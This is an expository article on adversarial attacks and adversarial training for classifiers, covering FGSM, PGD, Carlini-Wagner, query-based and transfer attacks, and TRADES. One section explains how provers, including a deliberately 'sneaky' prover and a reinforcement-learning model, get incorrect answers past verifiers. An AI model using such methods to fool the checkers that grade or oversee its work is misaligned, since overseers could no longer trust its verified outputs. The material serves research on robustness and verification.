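# Adversarial training of image and text classifiers, and its use in prover-verifier systems

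## Classifiers, verifiers and inputs made to mislead them

Adversarial training is a way of making a machine-learning classifier harder to mislead. During training, an algorithm searches for inputs that the classifier currently gets wrong, and the classifier then learns the right answers to them. Researchers developed the method for image recognition after finding in 2013 that changes almost invisible to a person could make an accurate network label photographs of different things as ostriches. They have since applied it to text and, more recently, to models that check the answers of other models.

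### Training on the average

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For example, a spam filter labels an email "spam" or "legitimate", and a digit recogniser labels a picture with a numeral. The classifier receives its input as numbers. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which much of this research began, each picture is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is 784 grey levels, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network computes a score for each label through a long chain of simple operations, then returns the label with the highest score. The operations depend on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters.

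Training adjusts a classifier's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad the classifier's output is on one labelled example. The common cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a short step against its slope and repeats this over many batches of examples. With the parameters held fixed, the slopes with respect to a picture's pixels can be calculated in the same way. These slopes show how to change the picture to raise the loss, and most attacks on image classifiers start from them.

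Written out, with $\theta$ for the parameters and $(x_i, y_i)$ for the $i$-th example and its label, ordinary training looks for

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{loss}(\theta, x_i, y_i).$$

This is an average over $N$ examples, so any guarantee it gives is also about an average. If the training examples are a large enough random sample from some source, the classifier should do about as well on fresh examples from the same source, and developers check this on examples they kept out of training. The formula gives no guarantee about inputs that somebody picks on purpose. In the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) call correct prediction on such inputs "completely orthogonal" to the problem that training solves, and conclude that the existence of adversarial examples should surprise nobody.

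Random testing can miss rare failures that a deliberate search might find. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) considers a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A test of a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of catching even one failure.

### What counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an input built to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Measuring how well a classifier withstands such inputs requires a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, what it knows, how much it may try and what its goal is. The attacker may accept any wrong label or need a particular one. For example, someone who writes malware gains only if a detector classifies it as harmless. Carlini and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible to refute or trivially false. An unrestricted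 attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the classifier would be right to change its answer.

The changed versions of an input that the threat model allows make up its perturbation set. For images, researchers usually define the set by distance. If $x$ is the original and $x + \delta$ the altered picture, the size of $\delta$ must not exceed a limit, epsilon ($\epsilon$). Two ways of measuring that size dominate:

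$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The first, the L-infinity norm, is the largest change to any single pixel. The second, the L2 norm, is the straight-line distance between the two pictures. Which of two changes is smaller can depend on the norm. Shifting all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 gives an L-infinity size of 0.1 and an L2 size of $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$, while turning one black pixel white gives a size of 1 under both norms. An L-infinity limit therefore permits a faint change everywhere, and an L2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the whole change on a few pixels.

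Both norms are substitutes for a condition that is harder to define, that the change leaves the content of the picture alone. Carlini and colleagues concede that this kind of threat model is "highly limited" and fits real attackers poorly. They defend it as an exact test that a classifier ought to pass, because a classifier that fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. The set of allowed perturbations can be quite different outside images. For example, someone hiding malware in a PDF file can add objects freely but can hardly remove any without corrupting the file, and the malware must still work afterwards.

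A white-box attacker can read the classifier's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, adds "gray-box" in its taxonomy for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a network's design but not its parameters. The case for white-box testing comes from Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows how it works. Few real attackers have the parameters, but a classifier that withstands every white-box attack within the threat model also withstands the black-box ones, whereas withstanding black-box attacks does not guarantee that it withstands white-box ones.

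Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack. If the perturbation set contains adversarial examples for an input but the attack finds none, the input counts as correctly labelled. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the classifier's true accuracy against all perturbations in the set.

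Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that for a common type of neural network the defender's problem is strictly harder in the worst case than the attacker's, provided a standard conjecture of complexity theory holds. The attacker has to determine whether any input in the set changes the classifier's answer, while the defender has to find parameters for which the answer stays the same on every input in the set. The result does not show how hard the defender's problem is for the networks people actually train, but it is consistent with the record of defences that later attacks broke.

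### How the problem came to light

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces the first attacks on classifiers to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get spam past a linear filter and leave the message readable. A linear filter adds up a fixed weight for each word, so a spammer who knows the weights knows which words to change. Non-linear classifiers looked safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a non-linear detector, and they credited the detector's complexity. Biggio and Roli

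attribute the result to the strategy, which suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this one.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, published in 2013 and posted online in 2017) described a stronger attack, which used the gradient of the detector's score to choose changes to a file. The experiments used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. Each file was described by how often certain keywords occurred in it, and the attacker could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear detector. Non-linear detectors were harder to evade. Neural networks in particular seemed to resist until the attack also made the altered files more like legitimate ones. An attacker without access to the detector could train a copy on as few as 100 files, attack the copy, and do nearly as well.

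Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same phenomenon without a security problem in mind. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to see which features of an image a deep network relies on, so they looked for the smallest change that would alter its label. The changes they found were almost invisible, whereas they had expected the background or the object's shape to change. They could produce such a change for every sample on every network they studied, and they named the altered images "adversarial examples".

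Their MNIST results show that a classifier can be accurate on average but fail in the worst case, and that the direction of a change to an image can matter far more than its size. Two small networks classified every training image correctly and misclassified about 1.6% of test images. Adversarial changes of roughly 0.06 per pixel (a root-mean-square average) reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, a larger disturbance, caused no errors in either network. In another comparison, accuracy was still 51% with noise of 1.0, which left the digits hardly readable.

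Adversarial examples built to mislead one network can also mislead others. Those that Szegedy and colleagues built against one network raised a second network's error rate from zero to 20%, and some misled networks trained on entirely separate images.

### When the input comes from a prover

A verifier is a classifier that takes a problem and a proposed solution as input and labels the solution "accept" or "reject" according to whether it judges the solution correct. Unusually for a classifier, its inputs come from a prover, often another model, that may gain from its mistakes. Even if nobody intends to mislead the verifier, any procedure that generates many solutions and keeps those the verifier scores highest will also keep incorrect ones that it scores highly by mistake. Accuracy on a fixed sample of solutions is then the wrong measure, because the sample does not resemble the solutions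 the verifier will judge once its verdicts determine which ones are kept.

A small calculation makes the point. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct solution and wrongly accepts 2% of incorrect ones. On a test set that is half correct and half incorrect, its accuracy is 99%. Now let a prover write 100 incorrect solutions to a problem and submit whichever one the verifier accepts. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%, so the prover succeeds with probability

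$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87.$$

With 35 attempts, the prover has a better than even chance of getting an incorrect solution accepted. To keep that chance to 2% over 100 attempts, the verifier could accept no more than about one in 5,000 incorrect solutions.

This figure depends heavily on the assumption that the verifier's errors are independent. Wrong solutions to the same problem tend to resemble each other, so a verifier that rejects one may reject them all. Suppose its errors all fall on a tenth of the problems, where it accepts 20% of incorrect solutions. The average is still 2%, but the prover now succeeds on only about 10% of problems, however many attempts it makes. In the extreme case, where the verifier accepts either all or none of the incorrect solutions to a given problem, 100 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one, and the figure falls to 2%. A prover that deliberately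 varies its attempts, or learns from earlier verdicts which errors the verifier tends to miss, may do better than 87%. The 2% average alone is compatible with any success rate from 2% to 100%, which is a good reason to measure the verifier under attack.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a language model write 100 solutions to each of a set of grade-school maths problems and returned the one that a trained verifier ranked highest. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. With a verifier of 6 billion parameters, results improved up to 400 candidates per problem and then began to fall. A longer search helped at first because the candidates included correct solutions. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues suggest that the search then started to turn up "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier", although nobody had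 trained the solution-writing model to deceive. This is a natural explanation, but they did not test it separately.

Training a model against a verifier puts more pressure on the verifier than using it to choose from a list. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on maths problems by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, and used a verifier to recheck answers that a simpler rule-based check had rejected. They compared an off-the-shelf verifier of 1.5 billion parameters with one of the same size that they had trained for the task. On a fixed set of difficult cases, the specially trained verifier recognised 62% of the correct answers, against 49% for the other, and was right more often when it accepted an answer. But it was a worse source of reward. The model in training found patterns that this verifier wrongly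 accepted, and its best average score on maths benchmarks was 55.6%, against 57.3% with the off-the-shelf verifier. The difference in final scores is modest, but a developer who chose the verifier with the higher accuracy on the fixed set would have ended up with the lower-scoring model.

A prover-verifier system makes this contest part of the verifier's training. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) set a trusted verifier against a stronger, untrusted prover that argues for an answer whether or not it is correct. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a helpful prover to convince the verifier of correct solutions and a sneaky prover to convince it of incorrect ones. The verifier should accept the helpful prover's correct answers (completeness) and reject incorrect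 answers from any prover (soundness). Soundness, like the robustness of an image classifier, depends on the worst-case input, so Kirchner and colleagues cite both 2013 discovery papers and describe their method as "adversarial training on the verifier".

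## How misleading images are computed

Attacks on image classifiers search the perturbation set for an image that the classifier gets wrong. They differ in what the attacker must know about the classifier and in how much computation they take. For a linear classifier, the simplest case, the attacker can compute the most damaging change exactly.

### The worst change to a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each input $x_i$ by a fixed weight $w_i$, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and chooses between two labels by the sign of the score:

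$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b.$$

Suppose the score is positive and an attacker may change each input by at most $\epsilon$. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker reduces every input that has a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and raises every input that has a negative weight by $\epsilon$. Each change takes $\epsilon |w_i|$ off the score, so the total drop is

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

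With 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.05 and an epsilon of 0.03, changing one input moves the score by 0.0015. Changing all 1,000 so that each lowers the score moves it by 1.5, so a score of +1 becomes −0.5 and the label flips. If each input instead went up or down by 0.03 at random, the changes would mostly cancel out, and the score would typically move by about $0.0015 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.05$, roughly a thirtieth as much.

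The worst-case shift in a linear classifier's output grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even if the limit on the change to each input stays the same. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) demonstrated this effect on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised the error rate to 99%.

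### One step along the gradient

A neural network is not linear, but over a short enough distance its loss nearly is. If $g_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to pixel $i$, then for a small change $\delta$

$$\text{loss}(x+\delta) \approx \text{loss}(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i.$$

The last term is a linear score with the slopes as weights, and the attacker now wants to raise it. The best change therefore moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its slope:

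$$\delta = \epsilon \,\text{sign}(g).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs white-box access and one gradient calculation per image. With an epsilon of 0.25, it made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, an epsilon of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87%. Goodfellow and colleagues took these results as evidence that near-linear behaviour is the main cause of adversarial examples.

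The method measures the slopes only at the original picture. Further away they may differ or even have the opposite sign, so one long step can miss a more damaging picture nearby.

### Many short steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to train networks and to test them. Under an L-infinity limit it works as follows:

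1. Add a random amount between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to each pixel, to start at a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current picture and move every pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the perturbation set. Any pixel that is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value returns to the limit, and any value below 0 or above 1 returns to 0 or 1.
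4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Restart from a new random point as often as the budget allows. The attack succeeds if any run produces a wrong label.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \text{loss}(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right),$$

where $\Pi$ stands for the projection. For example, suppose a pixel began at 0.50, epsilon is 0.03 and the pixel has reached 0.525. A step of 0.01 takes it to 0.535, and the projection returns it to 0.53. The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.

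Using only the sign of the gradient makes the step size easier to choose, because every pixel moves by exactly $\alpha$ however steep the loss is. The step size and the number of steps together determine how far a pixel can travel. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used ten steps of 2/255 with an epsilon of 8/255, so a pixel could travel 20/255, more than the full allowed range of 16/255. If the steps are too small or too few, the search stops before it reaches the most misleading images. If they are too large, pixels jump back and forth between the two limits and the search cannot settle. Each step also requires another gradient calculation, and a ten-step attack makes a training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

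More steps and more restarts make the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues attacked one adversarially trained MNIST network with an epsilon of 0.3 and increasing effort:

| Attack | Gradient calculations per picture | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
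| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The gains shrink as the attack uses more computation, which might suggest that the search is close to the worst case. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test pictures and found that the runs ended at widely separated points with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that there might be isolated points with a much higher loss that such a search would not find.

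### The smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and look for the highest loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead fixed the wrong label and looked for the smallest change that produces it. Such an attack is called targeted, and one that accepts any wrong label untargeted. For a target label $t$, the L2 version of their attack minimises

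$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right),$$

where $Z_i$ is the network's score for label $i$ before it converts the scores to probabilities. With $\kappa$ at zero, $f$ is positive as long as another label leads. Once $t$ has the highest score, $f$ is zero and only the size of the change is left to reduce. A larger $\kappa$ demands that $t$ win by a margin, which gives a more confident mistake.

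The constant $c$ sets how much weight the search gives to changing the label rather than keeping the change to the picture small. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. With $c$ above 1 it always succeeded, but made larger changes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore repeated the search with different values to find the smallest $c$ that worked. When they compared versions of the attack, they tried 20 values with 10,000 gradient steps each, for a total of 200,000 steps per picture.

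Two further choices made the search more reliable. The first was to write each pixel as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i)+1)$ and search over $w_i$, which keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 without clipping. The second was to use the gap between scores instead of the cross-entropy loss. The cross-entropy loss was about half a million times steeper at the adversarial example than at the original picture, so no single value of $c$ suited the whole search.

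The attack needs white-box access. It typically ran 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks under the L2 and L-infinity norms, but never took more than a few minutes per picture. It succeeded on every picture tested, and its L2 changes were at most half as large as those of the best earlier attacks. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the L-infinity version could produce any chosen label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

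A smallest-change attack also gives the size of the change it finds for each picture, so one run yields an estimate of robust accuracy at every epsilon. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) combines several modern attacks of this type to plot the whole curve of robust accuracy against epsilon.

### Attacks that use only queries

An attacker who cannot read the parameters can still observe how the output responds to changes in the input. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, estimated the gradient in this way. Their method adds a faint pattern of random noise to the picture and queries the classifier, then subtracts the same pattern and queries again. The difference between the two answers shows whether the pattern makes the target label more or less likely. An average over $n$ patterns $u_i$,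 each weighted by the difference it made, approximates the gradient:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[P(x+\sigma u_i) - P(x-\sigma u_i)\right]u_i,$$

where $P$ is the probability of the target label and $\sigma$ the strength of the noise. PGD then runs with this estimate in place of the true gradient.

Some services don't return the full list of probabilities. If the attacker sees only the top label and its score, the attack starts from a picture of the target class and gradually blends in the original while keeping the target label on top. If the attacker sees no score at all, the attack uses the share of noisy copies that receive the target label in place of the score. The table gives the results of targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier with an epsilon of 0.05. The last column gives the cost at $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the price of one commercial service that Ilyas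 and colleagues cite.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 | about $28 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | about $119 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | about $6,500 |

Hiding the scores thus did not prevent the attack, but it meant the attack needed far more queries, which made it slow. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) report in *HopSkipJumpAttack* that Google's image service then allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 2.7 million queries take 25 hours. A service might also notice many nearly identical pictures.

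Their own attack uses labels more efficiently. It starts from an image the classifier already mislabels and moves towards the original until it reaches the boundary where the label changes. There it queries the classifier on many slightly altered copies. To estimate the gradient's direction, it averages the alterations, adding those that keep the wrong label and subtracting those that lose it. It then takes a step in that direction, returns to the boundary at a point closer to the original, and repeats.

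*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients, though the attacker must be able to see the classifier's scores. The attack adds vertical stripes to the picture, then repeatedly shifts the colour of a randomly placed square to the edge of the allowed range, keeping each change only if it shrinks the correct label's lead. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. On three ImageNet networks, with an epsilon of 0.05, successful attacks took an average of 31 to 197 queries, and at most 0.3% of attacks failed to succeed within 10,000 queries. These counts are not comparable with those in the table because the attacks were untargeted, which is an easier task.

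### Transfer from one model to another

A transfer attack may need no queries. The attacker builds adversarial examples on its own model, called the surrogate, and submits them to the target model. The surrogate can be a public model trained on similar data, or the attacker can train one on the target's answers. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow used 800 queries to train a surrogate this way, and their examples misled a commercial system from Amazon 96% of the time and one from Google 89% of the time. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), examples transferred less well when the surrogate's gradients agreed less often in sign with the target's, which makes sense for attacks that use only the signs.

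When the attacker doesn't query the target model to correct the search, success depends heavily on which model the example was built on and which model it is meant to mislead. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, built examples on ResNet-50, a common image network, with an epsilon of 16/255. Ten signed gradient steps misled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, VGG-16, another network of the same broad type, 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, 7.5% of the time. Methods that average the gradient over nearby pictures transfer better. One of them, variance tuning, raised the rate to 70.8% on VGG-16 and 31.9% on the vision transformer. Targeted attacks are harder to transfer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that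 the chosen label almost never carried over unless they built the example on several models at once.

How well misleading images transfer between models also depends on whether each model has had adversarial training or some other defence. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with examples from an ordinarily trained copy, its accuracy fell only from 87.3% to 86.0%. Examples from a second adversarially trained copy reduced it to 64.2%. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) found the same pattern with nine attacks and 181 models. Transfer worked best when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended, and tests that used only undefended surrogates understated the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73.

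*Defense That Attacks* (2025) also finds that adversarially trained surrogates produce the most effective attacks on adversarially trained targets, but it reports that attacks from these surrogates transfer better in general. This conflicts with the results of Fenaux and colleagues for undefended targets. The two studies used different attacks, and *Defense That Attacks* allowed larger changes, which may explain the disagreement. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), the common test, which is untargeted and uses an epsilon of 16/255, can overestimate how well examples transfer.

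### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true figure, because every picture on which the attack fails counts as correctly labelled. The limit can be far too high, as it was for an early defence called defensive distillation. This method trains a network to reproduce another network's probabilities while dividing the scores by a large constant, such as 100, and removes the division afterwards. The finished network's scores are then about 100 times larger than usual, and its probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Earlier attacks relied on this gradient, and their success rate fell from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses the scores directly, succeeded on every picture. Making gradients useless in this way, without removing the adversarial examples, is a form of gradient masking.

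The same thing can happen unintentionally. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against L-infinity changes, tested it with PGD under L2 limits as well, and concluded that it had considerable resistance to those too. Andriushchenko and colleagues later attacked this network with an L2 limit of 2.5. PGD left it with 69.2% accuracy after one run and 36.0% after 100 restarts. Square Attack, a black-box attack, reduced accuracy to 2.4% in a single run because it uses only the network's scores and so avoids the gradients that made PGD ineffective. Not every black-box attack worked, however, as SignHunter left accuracy at 94.9%.

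The gap is often much smaller. On the CIFAR-10 networks that Bartoldson and colleagues studied, accuracy under 40 steps of PGD was only about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. But a tester who has run only one attack cannot tell how large the gap is. Scionis and colleagues point out that a high robust accuracy may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack. Running several attacks and counting a picture as misclassified if any of them succeeds can only bring the measured accuracy down towards the true accuracy. A lower limit on the true accuracy requires a proof that no picture in the perturbation set changes the classifier's answer.

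## Training image classifiers on attacked images

An attack that finds misleading images for testing a classifier can also supply images for training it. Adversarial training runs such an attack in every training step, against the classifier's current parameters. As the classifier improves, the attack has to find new images that mislead it.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images as they are. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss anywhere in its perturbation set:

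$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \text{loss}(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i).$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the developer solves the outer minimization. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

The objective is attractive because a low value rules out every allowed attack, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. For example, if the highest cross-entropy loss in an image's perturbation set is below 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, then the right label has more than half of the probability everywhere in the set, and no allowed change can alter the answer. For a large network, however, computing the exact inner maximum is impractical. Training instead uses the highest loss that an attack finds, which may be lower than the true maximum, so a small training loss does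 not guarantee that every allowed attack will fail.

The training loop with PGD as the attack is short:

1. Take a batch of labelled training images.
2. For each image, pick a random point in its perturbation set and run a fixed number of PGD steps from there, with the parameters held constant.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters at the attacked images, using the original labels.
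4. Move the parameters a short step against this gradient.
5. Discard the attacked images and go on to the next batch. Repeat for many epochs, or passes through the training set.

Restarts make PGD a stronger attack in testing, but Mądry and colleagues did not use them in training because each image already gets a new random start in every epoch.

### Danskin's theorem

Step 3 contains a shortcut. The quantity to minimise for each image is the worst-case loss

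$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\delta}\, \text{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

and the perturbation that attains the maximum depends on $\theta$. The loop ignores this dependence and treats the perturbation as a constant. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, gives conditions under which the shortcut is exact. The perturbation set must be compact (for images, this means closed and bounded), and the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ must exist and vary continuously with both $\theta$ and $\delta$. If a single perturbation $\delta^*$ then attains the maximum,

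$$\nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, \text{loss}(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

We can ignore how $\delta^*$ depends on $\theta$ because $\delta^*$ is already the attacker's best choice. A tiny change in $\theta$ may shift $\delta^*$ slightly, but this shift has no first-order effect on the loss.

Many real networks do not meet these conditions because they contain units whose output has kinks, such as ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. The gradient does not exist at a kink. Mądry and colleagues regard this as harmless because such points are so rare that training should practically never land on one.

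A more serious difficulty is that PGD finds a local maximum, a point with a higher loss than its surroundings, and an image with an even higher loss may exist elsewhere in the perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues answer that the theorem still applies to a smaller region in which the point found is the true maximum. A training step therefore reduces the loss at that adversarial example, though it may not reduce it at worse ones outside the region.

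Ties also cause trouble. If several perturbations attain the maximum, the theorem gives only the slope of $\varphi$ in a chosen direction $h$, and this is the largest of the slopes at the tied perturbations:

$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta^*} \; h \cdot \nabla_\theta\, \text{loss}(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

Mądry and colleagues concluded that a step against the gradient at any one of them would still lower the worst-case loss. Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, produced a counterexample. A simple case with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows what can go wrong. Suppose two perturbations of an image give the losses

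$$1 + 2a + b \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - a + b.$$

At $a = b = 0$ both losses equal 1, so the attack may return either perturbation. Suppose it returns the first, where the loss has gradient $(2, 1)$. A step of 0.1 against this gradient leads to $a = -0.2$ and $b = -0.1$. The loss at the first perturbation falls to 0.5, but the loss at the other rises to 1.1, which is now the worst case. A step of any size in this direction raises the worst-case loss, whereas lowering $b$ alone by 0.1 reduces both losses to 0.9.

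Latorre and colleagues proposed a correction, Danskin's Descent Direction. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the method uses a set of adversarial examples for each input and searches for the best weighted combination of their gradients. In the example above, a weight of one third on $(2, 1)$ and two thirds on $(-1, 1)$ gives $(0, 1)$, so the step lowers $b$ alone. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that robustness rose faster early in training and that training was more stable than with PGD. But plain PGD training still gave better results for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling values between layers, and they acknowledge that current theory cannot explain why. The case for the loop is therefore mainly empirical. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on attacked training images fell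 steadily.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained a small network against 40 steps of PGD with a step size of 0.01 and an epsilon of 0.3. After ordinary training, the network classified 99.2% of clean test digits correctly but only 6.4% of those attacked with FGSM. After adversarial training, it classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 89.3% of those under the strongest PGD attack.

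CIFAR-10 was harder. The PGD attack used in training took seven steps of 2/255, with an epsilon of 8/255. Two versions of one network were trained, the second with layers ten times as wide. The table shows how each version performed after training on clean, FGSM and PGD images.

| Network | Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
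| Narrow | Clean | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised the wide network's robust accuracy from 3.5% to 45.8% and lowered its clean accuracy by about eight points. Mądry and colleagues called the result significant "but still far from satisfactory".

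Training on one-step attacks produced no robustness to PGD. The wide network trained on FGSM images also classified FGSM images more accurately (95.1%) than clean ones (90.3%), even though the attack is meant to make images harder to classify. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to calculate a very restricted set of changes, and the network can learn to recognise the label from the change. The problem is less severe with a small epsilon, because the loss is then often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same images as PGD.

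A network needs more capacity to resist attacks than to classify clean images. The boundary between two classes must avoid the whole perturbation set around each image, so it may have to be much more intricate than one that only separates the images. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a network whose two convolutional layers had two and four filters, and repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks were accurate after ordinary training but gave every digit the same label after training against PGD. On CIFAR-10, the wider network gained 7.9 points of clean accuracy under PGD training but only 2.1 points of robust accuracy, so the extra capacity mostly reduced the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness.

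The MNIST network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter sets every pixel below some threshold to zero, so an attacker who can add at most 0.3 cannot affect the output for a pixel that is more than 0.3 below the threshold. This works well for white digits on a black background but would be of little use for colour photographs. When Mądry and colleagues built the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image. The adversarially trained network's accuracy also fell sharply soon after the attack's epsilon exceeded 0.3, the value used in training.

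### TRADES

PGD training offers no direct way to choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced a method with a setting for this, which they called TRADES. It starts from the observation that a classifier can fail under attack for two reasons. Either it already mislabels the original image, or it labels the original correctly but some allowed change moves the image across the boundary to another label. Hence

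$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

TRADES has a separate term for each. With $p_\theta(x)$ for the probabilities that the classifier gives to the labels, and in the notation of *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), it minimises the average over the training images of

$$\text{loss}(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \text{KL}\left(p_\theta(x+\delta)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\right).$$

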